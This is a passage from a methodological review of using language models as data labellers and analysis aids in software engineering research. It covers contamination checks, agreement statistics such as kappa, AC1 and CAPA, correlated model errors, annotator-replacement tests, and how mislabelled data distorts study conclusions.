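In a third study, by Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), the direction of the change depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of relevant warnings found, was 0.79 on the OWASP Java benchmark and 0.65 on 58 warnings from real projects. But the best F1 score by any model was slightly higher on the real projects (0.96) than on the benchmark (0.91). The code of those projects and the fixes for their flaws were also public, so the study did not compare seen with unseen data.

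### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

Lu and colleagues took 100 Juliet programs covering five types of flaw and changed only the text around the lines that cause the flaw. They removed hints, such as comments reading "FLAW" and function names that gave away the answer. They then applied transformations from a set of 26, which included renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two researchers checked that it still did the same thing.

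Ten models checked the original and rewritten programs for flaws. Their F1 scores, shown here out of 100, count a flaw as found only if the model also identifies the right cause. One prompt contained only the code, and the other also specified the type of flaw to look for.

| Model | Code only: original | Code only: rewritten | Flaw type named: original | Flaw type named: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
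| Average of ten | 53 | 27 | 62 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 23 | 96 | 80 |
| Grok 4 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 73 |
| QwQ-32B | 89 | 72 | 89 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 | 24 | 51 | 58 |

The average score halved with the first prompt, falling by 26.7 points, and fell by 14.5 points with the second. The paper gives these drops as percentages, but they are differences in points. Claude Sonnet 4 improved with the second prompt. In its answers, it recognised the transformations, and the researchers suggest that its training may have included such changes.

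These large drops are in an F1 score that counts a correct "vulnerable" label as a failure if the model doesn't also name the right cause. In the study's main experiment, models often still labeled a rewritten program "vulnerable" correctly but no longer named the right cause. A researcher who needs only the labels might therefore lose less accuracy than these figures suggest.

It is also unclear whether the original programs still contained their hints, because the paper describes hint removal as the first step in producing the rewritten set. If the originals kept comments that point to the flaw, some of the drop comes from losing those comments. The two sets also do not match exactly. The recall figures fit 50 vulnerable programs among the originals and 52 among the rewritten ones, although rewriting should not have changed that number.

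Even a perfectly matched comparison would leave two possible explanations for the drop in scores. Models may have memorised parts of Juliet, which is public, and rewriting the code would make the memorised text less useful, or irrelevant names and extra lines may distract them in any program. Applying the same transformations to private code that the models cannot have seen would help to distinguish these explanations. If scores fell just as much there, memorisation would be an unlikely cause.

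### Suggesting configurations for 49 optimisation tasks

Senthilkumar and Menzies attribute a finding of brittleness to Ahmed and colleagues, who did not measure it. In an earlier, related experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025), Senthilkumar and Menzies tested whether an LLM could suggest good starting points for 49 optimisation tasks, most of them from software engineering.

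Each task is a table in which every row is one possible configuration. In one example, the columns hold three settings of a data-processing system and the resulting throughput and delay. The aim is to find a row with high throughput and low delay while looking up the results of as few rows as possible. Looking up a row stands in for a step that takes a lot of time or computing power, such as building the software with those settings and running it. The papers call this step "labelling", but the label is a set of measured or simulated numbers rather than a category that someone assigns.

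To score a row, the researchers rescale each result to run from 0 to 1 and take its largest distance from the ideal:

distance = max |result − ideal|

If a configuration has a throughput of 0.9 (ideal 1) and a delay of 0.3 (ideal 0), the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so its distance is 0.3, the larger of the two. Lower distances are better, and one large gap is enough to give a configuration a bad score.

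The LLM enters at the start of the search:

1. The program looks up a few random rows and sorts them into "best" and "rest".
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro receives these rows, the column names and some summary statistics. It invents two configurations that should be better and two that should be worse.
3. An invented configuration has no results, so the program finds the most similar real row and uses the results stored there.
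4. A conventional search method starts from these rows and decides which ones to look up next.

The main competitor was a Gaussian process model, which estimates the result of every untested row and how uncertain that estimate is. It picks the row with the highest value of

μ + κσ

where μ is the predicted result, σ is the uncertainty, and κ sets how strongly the search favours rows it knows little about.

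LLM suggestions worked well on tasks with few variables and reasonably well on tasks with a moderate number. On tasks with many variables, the Gaussian process model was in the top-ranked group every time, while the LLM method was in it only 53% of the time. The LLM method still did slightly better than the remaining methods.

### How SynthCore pools suggestions

The 2026 paper by Senthilkumar and Menzies proposes a remedy called SynthCore. It runs many separate sessions with the model, each of which sees a handful of rows with their results and suggests something better. No session sees what the others suggested. The program looks up the real row closest to each suggestion, pools all the rows it has looked up and returns the best one. With L random rows at the start and M sessions that each see N rows, the total number of lookups is

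L + M × (N + 1)

According to the abstract, SynthCore used "data labeled by LLMs, without any human opinions", but the paper's description of the method shows that the results come from the stored tables. The model suggests which settings to try, and each suggestion is judged by its measured or simulated outcome.

This makes the task very different from assigning a category. If each session has a 10% chance of suggesting an excellent configuration, twenty independent sessions have an 88% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), and looking up the results shows which one it is. Bad suggestions use up some lookups but do no other harm.

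Suppose a researcher asks a model 20 times whether a warning is a false alarm, and only two of the answers are right. The researcher has no stored result to identify those two, and a majority vote would choose the wrong label. If a test could settle the question, the researcher could use its result as the label. Pooling can therefore help with labelling when the model produces something checkable, such as the inputs that Zhang and Chen's system searches for to trigger a suspected flaw, but it does not make a category label more reliable when that label can't be checked.

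The table shows how often each method was in the top-ranked group, which several methods can share.

| Variables | One LLM session (earlier results) | Gaussian process (earlier results) | SynthCore | Gaussian process (new results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 100% | 55% | 86% | 43% |
| Moderate | 64% | 64% | 85% | 77% |
| Many | 53% | 100% | 71% | 68% |

On tasks with many variables, SynthCore leads the Gaussian process model by three percentage points, which is less than one task if the group has 19 tasks, as the paper states. This supports a weaker claim than Senthilkumar and Menzies' conclusion that pooling solves the problem with many variables.

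The improvement from 53% to 71% is also uncertain, because the earlier and new results do not seem to cover the same tasks. The rounded percentages are consistent with 11, 11 and 15 tasks in the earlier tables and 14, 13 and 19 in the new ones. One conventional method, Explore, rose from 7% to 37% on tasks with many variables. Adding a strong competitor to the ranking would not normally cause that rise. The new tables omit the single-session method, so they cannot show directly that pooling beats it.

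The number of lookups is unclear too. The main results use a budget of 20 lookups, and 12 of those (60%) go to the random rows at the start. That leaves eight, but elsewhere the paper sets M at 20 or 30 sessions, each needing at least one lookup. If SynthCore looked up more rows than its competitors, the comparison would favour it.

Extra lookups could matter because even random picks become effective fairly quickly. The paper estimates how many are needed for a 95% chance of finding a nearly optimal row, assuming that about 8.3% of rows qualify:

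n = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − 0.083)

This comes to about 35 rows, although the paper gives roughly 60. But the researchers found no significant improvement when they raised the budget from 20 to as much as 100, so a difference in lookups may not have affected the ranking much.

These experiments also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, so they do not show how well current models handle such tasks.

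### Are problems with many variables unfamiliar?

Senthilkumar and Menzies attribute the poor results on tasks with many variables to a lack of similar problems in the model's training data. As evidence, they cite tables that compare tasks with few, a moderate number of, and many variables, but those tables don't measure how familiar each task was.

Some of the tasks with many variables involve well-known software, such as the video encoder x264, with 16 settings, and an SQL database, with 38. A model's training data probably includes plenty of documentation about both kinds of software, and it might include less about an obscure system with only three settings.

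More variables also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to training data. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, while the prompt still shows only a few examples. The lookup step may also get worse. When a configuration has 20 settings, the table row closest to the model's suggestion can still differ from it in several settings, so a good suggestion may lead to a poor row.

Senthilkumar and Menzies report that the problem persisted when they combined variables to make the tasks smaller, which is some evidence against size being the only cause. However, combined variables may be harder for a language model to interpret than the original settings, which could cancel out the benefit of having fewer variables.

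The paper groups tasks inconsistently. Under its stated rule, tasks with fewer than 6 variables are low-dimensional, those with 6 to 11 are medium, and the rest are high. Four tasks have exactly 11 variables and should be medium, but the paper's table lists one as low and three as high. The group sizes in the text are 12, 14 and 19, which total 45 tasks instead of 49, while the labels in the table give 16, 13 and 20. Moving four tasks probably would not erase the earlier gap between 53% and 100%, but it could easily change a three-point lead.

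A more direct test would keep the size of each task fixed and change how much the model can recognise. The 2025 study by Senthilkumar and Menzies includes the column names in the prompt to activate the model's background knowledge. Replacing names such as "throughput" with "column 4" would leave the numbers and the search space unchanged. If the suggestions became much worse, the model must have been relying on its knowledge of the domain. If they stayed the same on the large tasks, that knowledge could not have been helping much, and the number of variables would more likely explain the poor results.

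## Why can labellers agree and still be wrong?

Agreement shows that labellers apply a similar standard, but that standard can be wrong. For example, three raters and GPT-4 all approved an inaccurate summary of a plugin method. How misleading agreement is depends mainly on whether the labellers make the same mistakes and how common each label is.

### Reliability and validity

A labelling process is reliable if repeating it gives the same label, whether with the same labeller or a different one. It is valid if it gives the right label. A script that calls every warning a false alarm is perfectly reliable but wrong about every genuine warning.

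In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether descriptions of 567 rituals mentioned features such as dancing or singing. Four of the models answered each question ten times. When a model's ten answers were nearly unanimous, they matched an expert's label 81% of the time, compared with 68% when no more than half of them agreed. Consistency was therefore a useful sign of accuracy. But about 84% of the expert's labels were "absent", so a script that always answered "absent" would have done roughly as well as the nearly unanimous answers.

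### Two models with the same errors

Suppose two models label functions as vulnerable or safe, and each is right 80% of the time. Both are wrong on 15% of the functions, and each is wrong alone on another 5%. They agree on 90% of the functions, because both are right on 75% and both are wrong on 15%. If each model uses the two labels equally often, kappa is 0.80. Yet 15 of every 90 agreed labels, or one in six, are wrong.

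If the errors were independent, both models would be right on 64% of the functions and both would be wrong on 4%. They would agree on only 68%, but about 94% of the agreed labels would be right.

| Both models wrong on | Agreement | Kappa | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of functions | 60% | 0.20 | 0% |
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 0.36 | 6% |
| 15% | 90% | 0.80 | 17% |
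| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

Each model is 80% accurate in every row, so more agreement here means that more of the agreed labels are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.5 for agreement between models, which would reject the pair with independent errors and accept the pair that shares most of its errors.

A researcher can't tell from the agreement score which situation they are in. Two models that are each 95% accurate and never wrong on the same function would also agree on 90% of functions, with a kappa of 0.80, and every label they agreed on would be right.

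### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
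|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were more accurate, but models from different companies still shared many. On Helm, the study's regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same answer to about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

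Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people who did not know the answer would often pick the same one too. Mistakes in the answer key could also raise the figures, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error. This could partly explain why the figures rise with accuracy. A more accurate model makes fewer real errors, so mistakes in the key would account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

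The study also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to labelling. The researchers rated some of the same pairings by hand and treated the gap between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. This figure probably overstates how much the models share errors, because a mistake in the human rating counts as an error for every model.

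For labels with only two values, two wrong answers always match, so the share of matching wrong answers says nothing. The useful figure is how often both models are wrong on the same item, compared with what their accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that makes this comparison. Cohen's kappa adjusts for how often each labeller uses each label, but it does not adjust for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. CAPA does:

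CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two-valued labels without probabilities, the expected agreement between models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. When there are more than two options, it counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Applied to the pairs described above, the simple version gives these results:

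| Pair of models | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, both wrong on 15% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 68% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 95% accurate, never wrong together | 90% | 0.80 | −0.05 |

CAPA gives different scores to the two pairs that have the same kappa. But calculating it requires each model's accuracy, so a researcher still needs reference labels for at least a sample of the items.

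Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding, although both studies used the same HuggingFace leaderboard. Both tested models from 2025 or earlier, and neither included software engineering labels.

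Shared errors also make one model's labels a poor reference for scoring another. In the example with errors shared on 15% of functions, a researcher who scored one model against the other would report an accuracy of 90% instead of 80%. Kim and colleagues found this problem on real questions, where models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

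Two sessions of the same model are even less independent. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) studied whether code follows the rules that developers write for coding agents, such as a ban on one part of a program importing another. Two sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 with different prompts proposed the labels, and a person made every final decision. Ghimire and Damian describe agreement between the sessions as evidence of "consistency, not correctness".

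### When one label is rare

A person and a model label 1,000 functions, most of which are safe:

| | Model: vulnerable | Model: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: vulnerable** | 10 | 25 |
| **Person: safe** | 25 | 940 |

They agree on 95% of the functions. But each of them calls 96.5% of the functions safe, so they would agree often even if they assigned labels at random. Chance agreement is 0.965² + 0.035² = 0.9325, which gives

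κ = (0.95 − 0.9325) / (1 − 0.9325) ≈ 0.26

The low kappa reflects a real problem. At least one of them called 60 functions vulnerable, and they agreed on only 10 of those.

Some researchers prefer a coefficient called AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed because kappa can be low even when labellers agree on almost everything. Kappa estimates chance agreement as if the labellers assigned every label at random, in their usual proportions. AC1 assumes that they guess only on some of the items, and it estimates less guessing when one label dominates. For two labels, where q is the average share of one of them, its estimate of chance agreement is

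2q(1 − q)

In the example, the chance agreement for AC1 is 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 ≈ 0.068, so AC1 is (0.95 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068) ≈ 0.95. If both labellers used each label half the time, AC1 and kappa would be equal.

Changing the coefficient doesn't change the labels, so the person and the model still disagree about most of the possibly vulnerable functions. AC1 can even be higher for a model that finds no vulnerable functions. If the model called all 1,000 functions safe, it would disagree with the person on only 35. AC1 would rise to 0.96, while kappa would fall to 0.

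A high AC1 fairly describes how rarely the labellers differ on a randomly chosen function. For a study of vulnerabilities, it also matters whether they find the same vulnerable functions, so the study should report all four counts. It can also report agreement on the rare label, which is twice the number of functions both labelled "vulnerable", divided by the total number of "vulnerable" labels. Here that is 20 out of 70, or 29%.

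Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* when three small models labelled answers from medical chatbots. One question was whether an answer recommended laboratory tests or a specialist. Each pair of models agreed on 96% to 98% of the answers, but the kappas were 0, 0 and 0.375. These figures are consistent with Llama almost never labelling an answer yes, OLMo labelling about 2.4% yes and Qwen about 3.8%, with OLMo and Qwen both labelling only 1.2% yes.

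On the study's other two questions, the Llama model answered yes for nearly every item. Its kappas with the other models were again close to zero, but raw agreement was as low as 16%. When one labeller almost always gives the same answer, kappa can therefore be near zero whether raw agreement is very high or very low.

In the extreme case, both labellers use the same single label for every item. Chance agreement is then 1, so the kappa formula divides zero by zero. Ghimire and Damian found complete agreement between their two model sessions in a check of 100 commits, but reported no kappa because nearly all the items had the same label.

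### Errors in one direction

Kappa does not show whether a model's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable and that two models each mislabel 240 of the 1,000.

| | Vulnerable functions missed | Safe functions flagged | Agreement with reference | Kappa | Functions called vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 120 | 76% | 0.43 | 300 |
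| Model B | 0 | 240 | 76% | 0.53 | 540 |

Model A's errors cancel out in the total, but Model B overestimates the number of vulnerable functions by 80%. Model B still has the higher kappa. Both values are in the range researchers often call moderate, so researchers could not detect this difference from kappa alone.

Goodall and colleagues found that people tended to miss behaviours that were present, while most models reported behaviours that were absent. Two people separately labelled each ritual for six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as marching or praying in unison, and then settled their differences. Individual coders missed 51% of the cases where the behaviour was present, averaged across the six kinds, but wrongly reported it in only 4% of the cases where it was absent. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrongly reported it in more than 98% of the cases where it was absent.

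The two people agreed on 89% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.57, but they tended to miss things. Neither figure shows this, so a researcher has to count misses and false positives separately to see it.

### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these error counts depend on reference labels, which may be wrong. If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, while a model that makes the same mistakes as the reference scores 100%. In software engineering data, for example, a perfect model scored on the old vulnerability labels would be marked wrong on every label that Zhang and Chen's tests corrected.

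Reference labels can be wrong even when the labellers agree well. Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, tested models on two collections of arguments. Seven crowd workers had labelled each sentence in one collection, with a kappa of 0.723, just above a common threshold of 0.7. Yet the researchers warn that some argument datasets contain off-topic entries, text that is not an argument, and conclusions restated as if they were reasons. A model that correctly rejects such an entry may be marked wrong.

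Researchers often try to improve the reference labels by taking a majority vote or having people discuss their disagreements. This can remove individual mistakes, but it also makes the reference labels easier to match. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models generally agreed more with the majority of three coders than with the individual coders, even though the texts and the models' labels were the same in both comparisons.

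In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people gave the same label as each other 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585. The best model matched the reference 79.9% of the time, but the reference labels were ones people had settled on after comparing their answers. The two percentages therefore don't show that the model is as good as a person. A fairer comparison would score each person and the model against the same reference, made without that person's labels.

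People can also agree because one of them has seen the other's answer. In Ghimire and Damian's study, the second reviewer saw the first author's label and the model's reason before deciding. For rules that the code seemed to break from the start, the second reviewer accepted 49 of 51 labels. The kappa was 0.92, but Ghimire and Damian acknowledge that independent labelling might have produced less agreement. The first author had also seen the model's proposals, so a persuasive mistake by the model could have influenced both.

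### Questions without a single right answer

Labellers can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. The people who rated the conciseness of code summaries barely agreed, and they may have wanted different things. A newcomer to a project might need an explanation that its maintainer would find too long.

If 60% of readers find a summary too long and 40% find it the right length, a majority vote produces the label "too long" and discards the other view. A model that always predicts the majority label then gets a perfect score, although it disagrees with 40% of readers. In a study of how developers read summaries, the majority label would hide the result, which is the 60–40 split.

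Legitimate differences between raters can look the same as careless labelling in an agreement score. Asking people to rate the same items again after a few weeks would help distinguish them. If raters repeat their own ratings but still differ from each other, they probably have different but stable standards. If they contradict themselves, the instructions may be vague or the raters may not be paying attention.

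### What low agreement reveals

On tasks that do have one right answer, disagreement between labellers is stronger evidence about their accuracy than agreement is. When two labellers give an item different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so if they differ on 22% of the items, their average error rate must be at least 11%. Agreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because two labellers can give the same wrong label to every item.

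Ghimire and Damian used disagreements between two model sessions to find gaps in their labelling instructions. In a pilot with 40 rules that the code appeared to follow, the sessions agreed on 78% of the labels (kappa 0.39). The instructions did not cover code loaded while the program runs or dependencies declared only in build files. After the researchers added instructions for these cases, agreement rose to 95% and kappa to 0.72. However, the sessions relabelled the same 40 rules that had revealed the gaps, so agreement on new rules might be lower.

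Agreement also indicated which tasks suited the models. The sessions agreed on 94% to 100% of labels for facts that anyone can look up, such as whether a folder exists. They agreed on only 84% of labels for the rules that seemed broken from the start, where the label depends on what a developer meant. This fits the correlation of 0.65 that Ahmed and colleagues found across tasks, although the sessions' agreement is weak evidence that any particular label is correct.

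Models sometimes agree with each other less than people do. In the ethnographic study, the average kappa on the six synchronised behaviours was 0.23 between models and 0.57 between people. The models' low agreement was an accurate warning sign of poor labelling, since even the best model had an F1 score of only 0.54. This result is consistent with the research on correlated errors, which found that errors overlapped most among accurate models.

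The choice of models probably lowered the figure too. Llama 3.2 3B output "present" almost every time, which pushes kappa towards zero. Perplexity Sonar, which can search the web, received only the ritual's name and some bibliographic details, not the description given to the other models. If the average covers all 21 pairs of the seven models, 11 pairs include at least one of these two.

In this study too, models tended to do better on the behaviours that people labelled more consistently (a correlation of 0.61, based on only six behaviours). But on synchronised singing, where the two people agreed with a kappa of 0.92, the models' average F1 score was just 0.57.

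### The alternative annotator test

A researcher who wants to replace a person with a model needs a decision rule, and a single agreement score does not supply one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that asks whether the model represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does. It requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows for fixed labels:

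1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate how many of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and how many gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Count the share of items on which the model did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. The paper uses 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
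4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model and one person match the other labellers equally well on 65 of 100 warnings, the model does better on 15, and the person does better on 20. The model then does at least as well as the person on a share of 0.80, and the person does at least as well as the model on 0.85. The model does not pass against this person with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.20), but it does with an allowance of 0.2 (p < 0.01). A model can pass while being somewhat worse than the person because the test allows a limited loss in exchange for cheaper labels.

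Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. For images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

The test compares the model and the person with the same group, which removes the unfair comparison with a pooled reference. But it still uses the other people's labels in place of the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible labeller under this test always gives the majority label. If most people make the same mistake, a model has to repeat it to get the best score. On the summary of the plugin method, a model that flagged the error would score lower than one that approved the summary, as the three raters did.

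*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, works when different people have labelled different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much alpha falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, it may fall to 0.56 after the replacement.

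The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of which concerned software. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting the best result from up to five kinds of prompt raised the number to 95, but trying several prompts on the same items also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90 and replacing one human label with a model's reduced it to 0.61 at best. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar pattern with static analysis warnings.

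Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other, because the allowed loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, even random labels sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The conciseness ratings, at 0.24, would barely meet that threshold.

The simulations also included two groups of people with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. A researcher who wants to represent both views can run the test separately within each group. A stricter version of the test also fails a model that raises agreement too much, because such a model would hide real differences between people.

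One of the 20 datasets, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, could be checked against labels from outside the group of raters. The average person labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging for tasks that people do well, but it doesn't show how the test would perform when most people make the same mistake. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that any test based on human labels has this limitation.

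## How do wrong labels distort a study, and which checks help?

Most studies report totals and comparisons, so the damage from wrong labels depends on how the errors add up. Suppose 100 of 1,000 commits are bug fixes. A model finds 80% of the bug fixes and correctly rejects 90% of the other commits:

| | Labelled "bug fix" | Labelled "other" |
|---|---|---|
| **100 bug fixes** | 80 | 20 |
| **900 other commits** | 90 | 810 |

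The study reports 170 bug fixes, or 17% of commits instead of the true 10%, and fewer than half of those 170 are bug fixes. The model's accuracy is still 89%. The total is too high because other commits outnumber bug fixes nine to one, so a 10% error rate on them produces more false positives than correct finds.

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total. Let p be the true share of bug fixes, Se (sensitivity) the share of bug fixes that the model finds, and Sp (specificity) the share of other commits that it correctly rejects. The reported share is made up of correct finds and false positives:

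reported = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (reported + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10

This corrects the total but does not show which commits are mislabeled. It also needs accurate error rates. If the researcher thinks the specificity is 0.85 when it is 0.90, the formula gives 3% instead of 10%.

### When error rates differ between groups

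Suppose a researcher compares two projects, each with 1,000 commits, of which 10% are bug fixes. The model finds 80% of the bug fixes in each project. Its specificity is 0.90 in the first project, where developers also write "fix" in the messages of formatting changes, and 0.95 in the second.

| Share of bug fixes | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10% | 10% |
| Reported by the model | 17% | 12.5% |
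| Corrected with each project's own error rates | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 13.1% | 6.9% |

The reported difference of 4.5 percentage points is entirely false, yet it is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Labelling more commits would only make it look more certain. Correcting both projects with the average error rates widens the gap to 6.2 points.

Unequal error rates can also reverse a real difference. If 12% of the commits in the second project were bug fixes, the model would label 14% of commits there and 17% in the first project as bug fixes, so the project with the smaller share of bug fixes would seem to have the larger one.

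Error rates that are the same in both groups shrink a real difference between them, though they cannot create a false one. With the first project's error rates in both groups, true shares of 10% and 20% would be measured as 17% and 24%, and the smaller gap is easier to miss. Researchers therefore need to know the error rates in every group they compare.

### The prompt-quality study

In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) checked for this kind of variation before using model labels. They studied 265 pull requests (proposed code changes) whose developers had shared a link to a ChatGPT conversation, to find out which qualities of a prompt are associated with ChatGPT producing code and with developers using it.

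Each prompt received a score from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether it includes concrete technical material, such as code or error messages (*context*), how precisely it defines the task (*specificity*), and whether it gives a way to check the answer (*verification*).

Two researchers separately scored 80 of the prompts without seeing ChatGPT's scores, then discussed their differences. A third person decided the cases they couldn't resolve. The table compares ChatGPT's scores with the final human scores. The last two columns, calculated from the study's average errors, show how many points too low or too high ChatGPT's scores were in total.

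| Quality | Weighted kappa | Average bias | Points too low | Points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.53 | −0.45 | 37 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.43 | −0.20 | 21 | 5 |
| Verification | 0.32 | −0.04 | 15 | 12 |

Context has the highest agreement (kappa) but also the largest bias, so a researcher who checked only kappa would have trusted the model most on the quality whose average it distorts most.

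Agreement also varied with the pull request's outcome. Each cell below shows the weighted kappa and who scored that quality in the final data.

| Outcome (prompts checked) | Context | Specificity | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers used ChatGPT's code (27) | 0.43, people | 0.05, people | 0.07, people |
| ChatGPT wrote code that developers did not use (16) | 0.31, people | 0.28, people | 0.67, model |
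| ChatGPT gave advice but no code (24) | 0.62, people | 0.44, model | −0.08, people |
| Project closed the request without merging it (13) | 0.54, people | 0.58, model | −0.02, people |

The rule was to accept the model's scores where kappa was at least about 0.40 and there was little sign of systematic bias. The model's context scores showed such bias, so people kept scoring context everywhere. The model could therefore supply at most 176 of the 795 scores (22%).

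Some of these decisions rest on little evidence. The decision to have the model score specificity for closed requests was based on 13 prompts. On those prompts, the two human raters had a kappa of −0.57 before they discussed their scores, which means they agreed less often than chance would predict.

A more serious problem is that the rule assigns different labellers to groups that the study compares. Sserunjogi and colleagues compare the first two rows of the table to find what is associated with developers using the code, but people scored verification in the first row and ChatGPT scored it in the second. In this comparison, each extra point for verification was associated with about eight times the odds of use.

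The same thing happens in the comparison between prompts that produced code and prompts that produced only advice. People scored the specificity of the code prompts, while ChatGPT scored the advice-only prompts. Each extra point for specificity multiplied the odds of getting code by more than 60, with a confidence interval from about 9 to nearly 490. ChatGPT's specificity scores were too low on average, and if that also holds for the advice-only prompts, the estimate exaggerates the effect.

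These are the study's two largest effects, and both appear where the labeller changes along with the outcome, so part of each effect could come from that change. The effects may still be real, especially for verification, where ChatGPT agreed fairly well with people in the group it scored. Repeating the comparisons with only human scores would be a useful first test. Those scores already exist for 43 prompts in the first comparison and 67 in the second.

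### Conclusions that depend on the model and prompt

Error rates also depend on which model and prompt the researcher chooses. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to a wrong conclusion. Their 37 labelling tasks come from social science, not software engineering, and include detecting a writer's stance and classifying political statements.

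One study used 18 models to label texts, with at least five prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, it ran the same regression with human labels and then with a model's labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion about statistical significance.

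| Source of labels | Found a false difference | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The paper's headline range of 31% to 50% comes from the last column, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The range is therefore not the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that came out wrong.

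Random labels rarely produced a false difference, because random errors are about equally common in both groups. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but produced false differences three times as often. This fits the two-project example, where unequal error rates caused the false difference.

A researcher who tries many models and prompts can usually find a combination that gives the desired answer. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a false difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one reversed its direction. With only the seven best models, researchers could still create a false difference in 70% of cases.

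High accuracy did not rule out wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion was unrelated to how well people agreed with each other, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee reliable conclusions.

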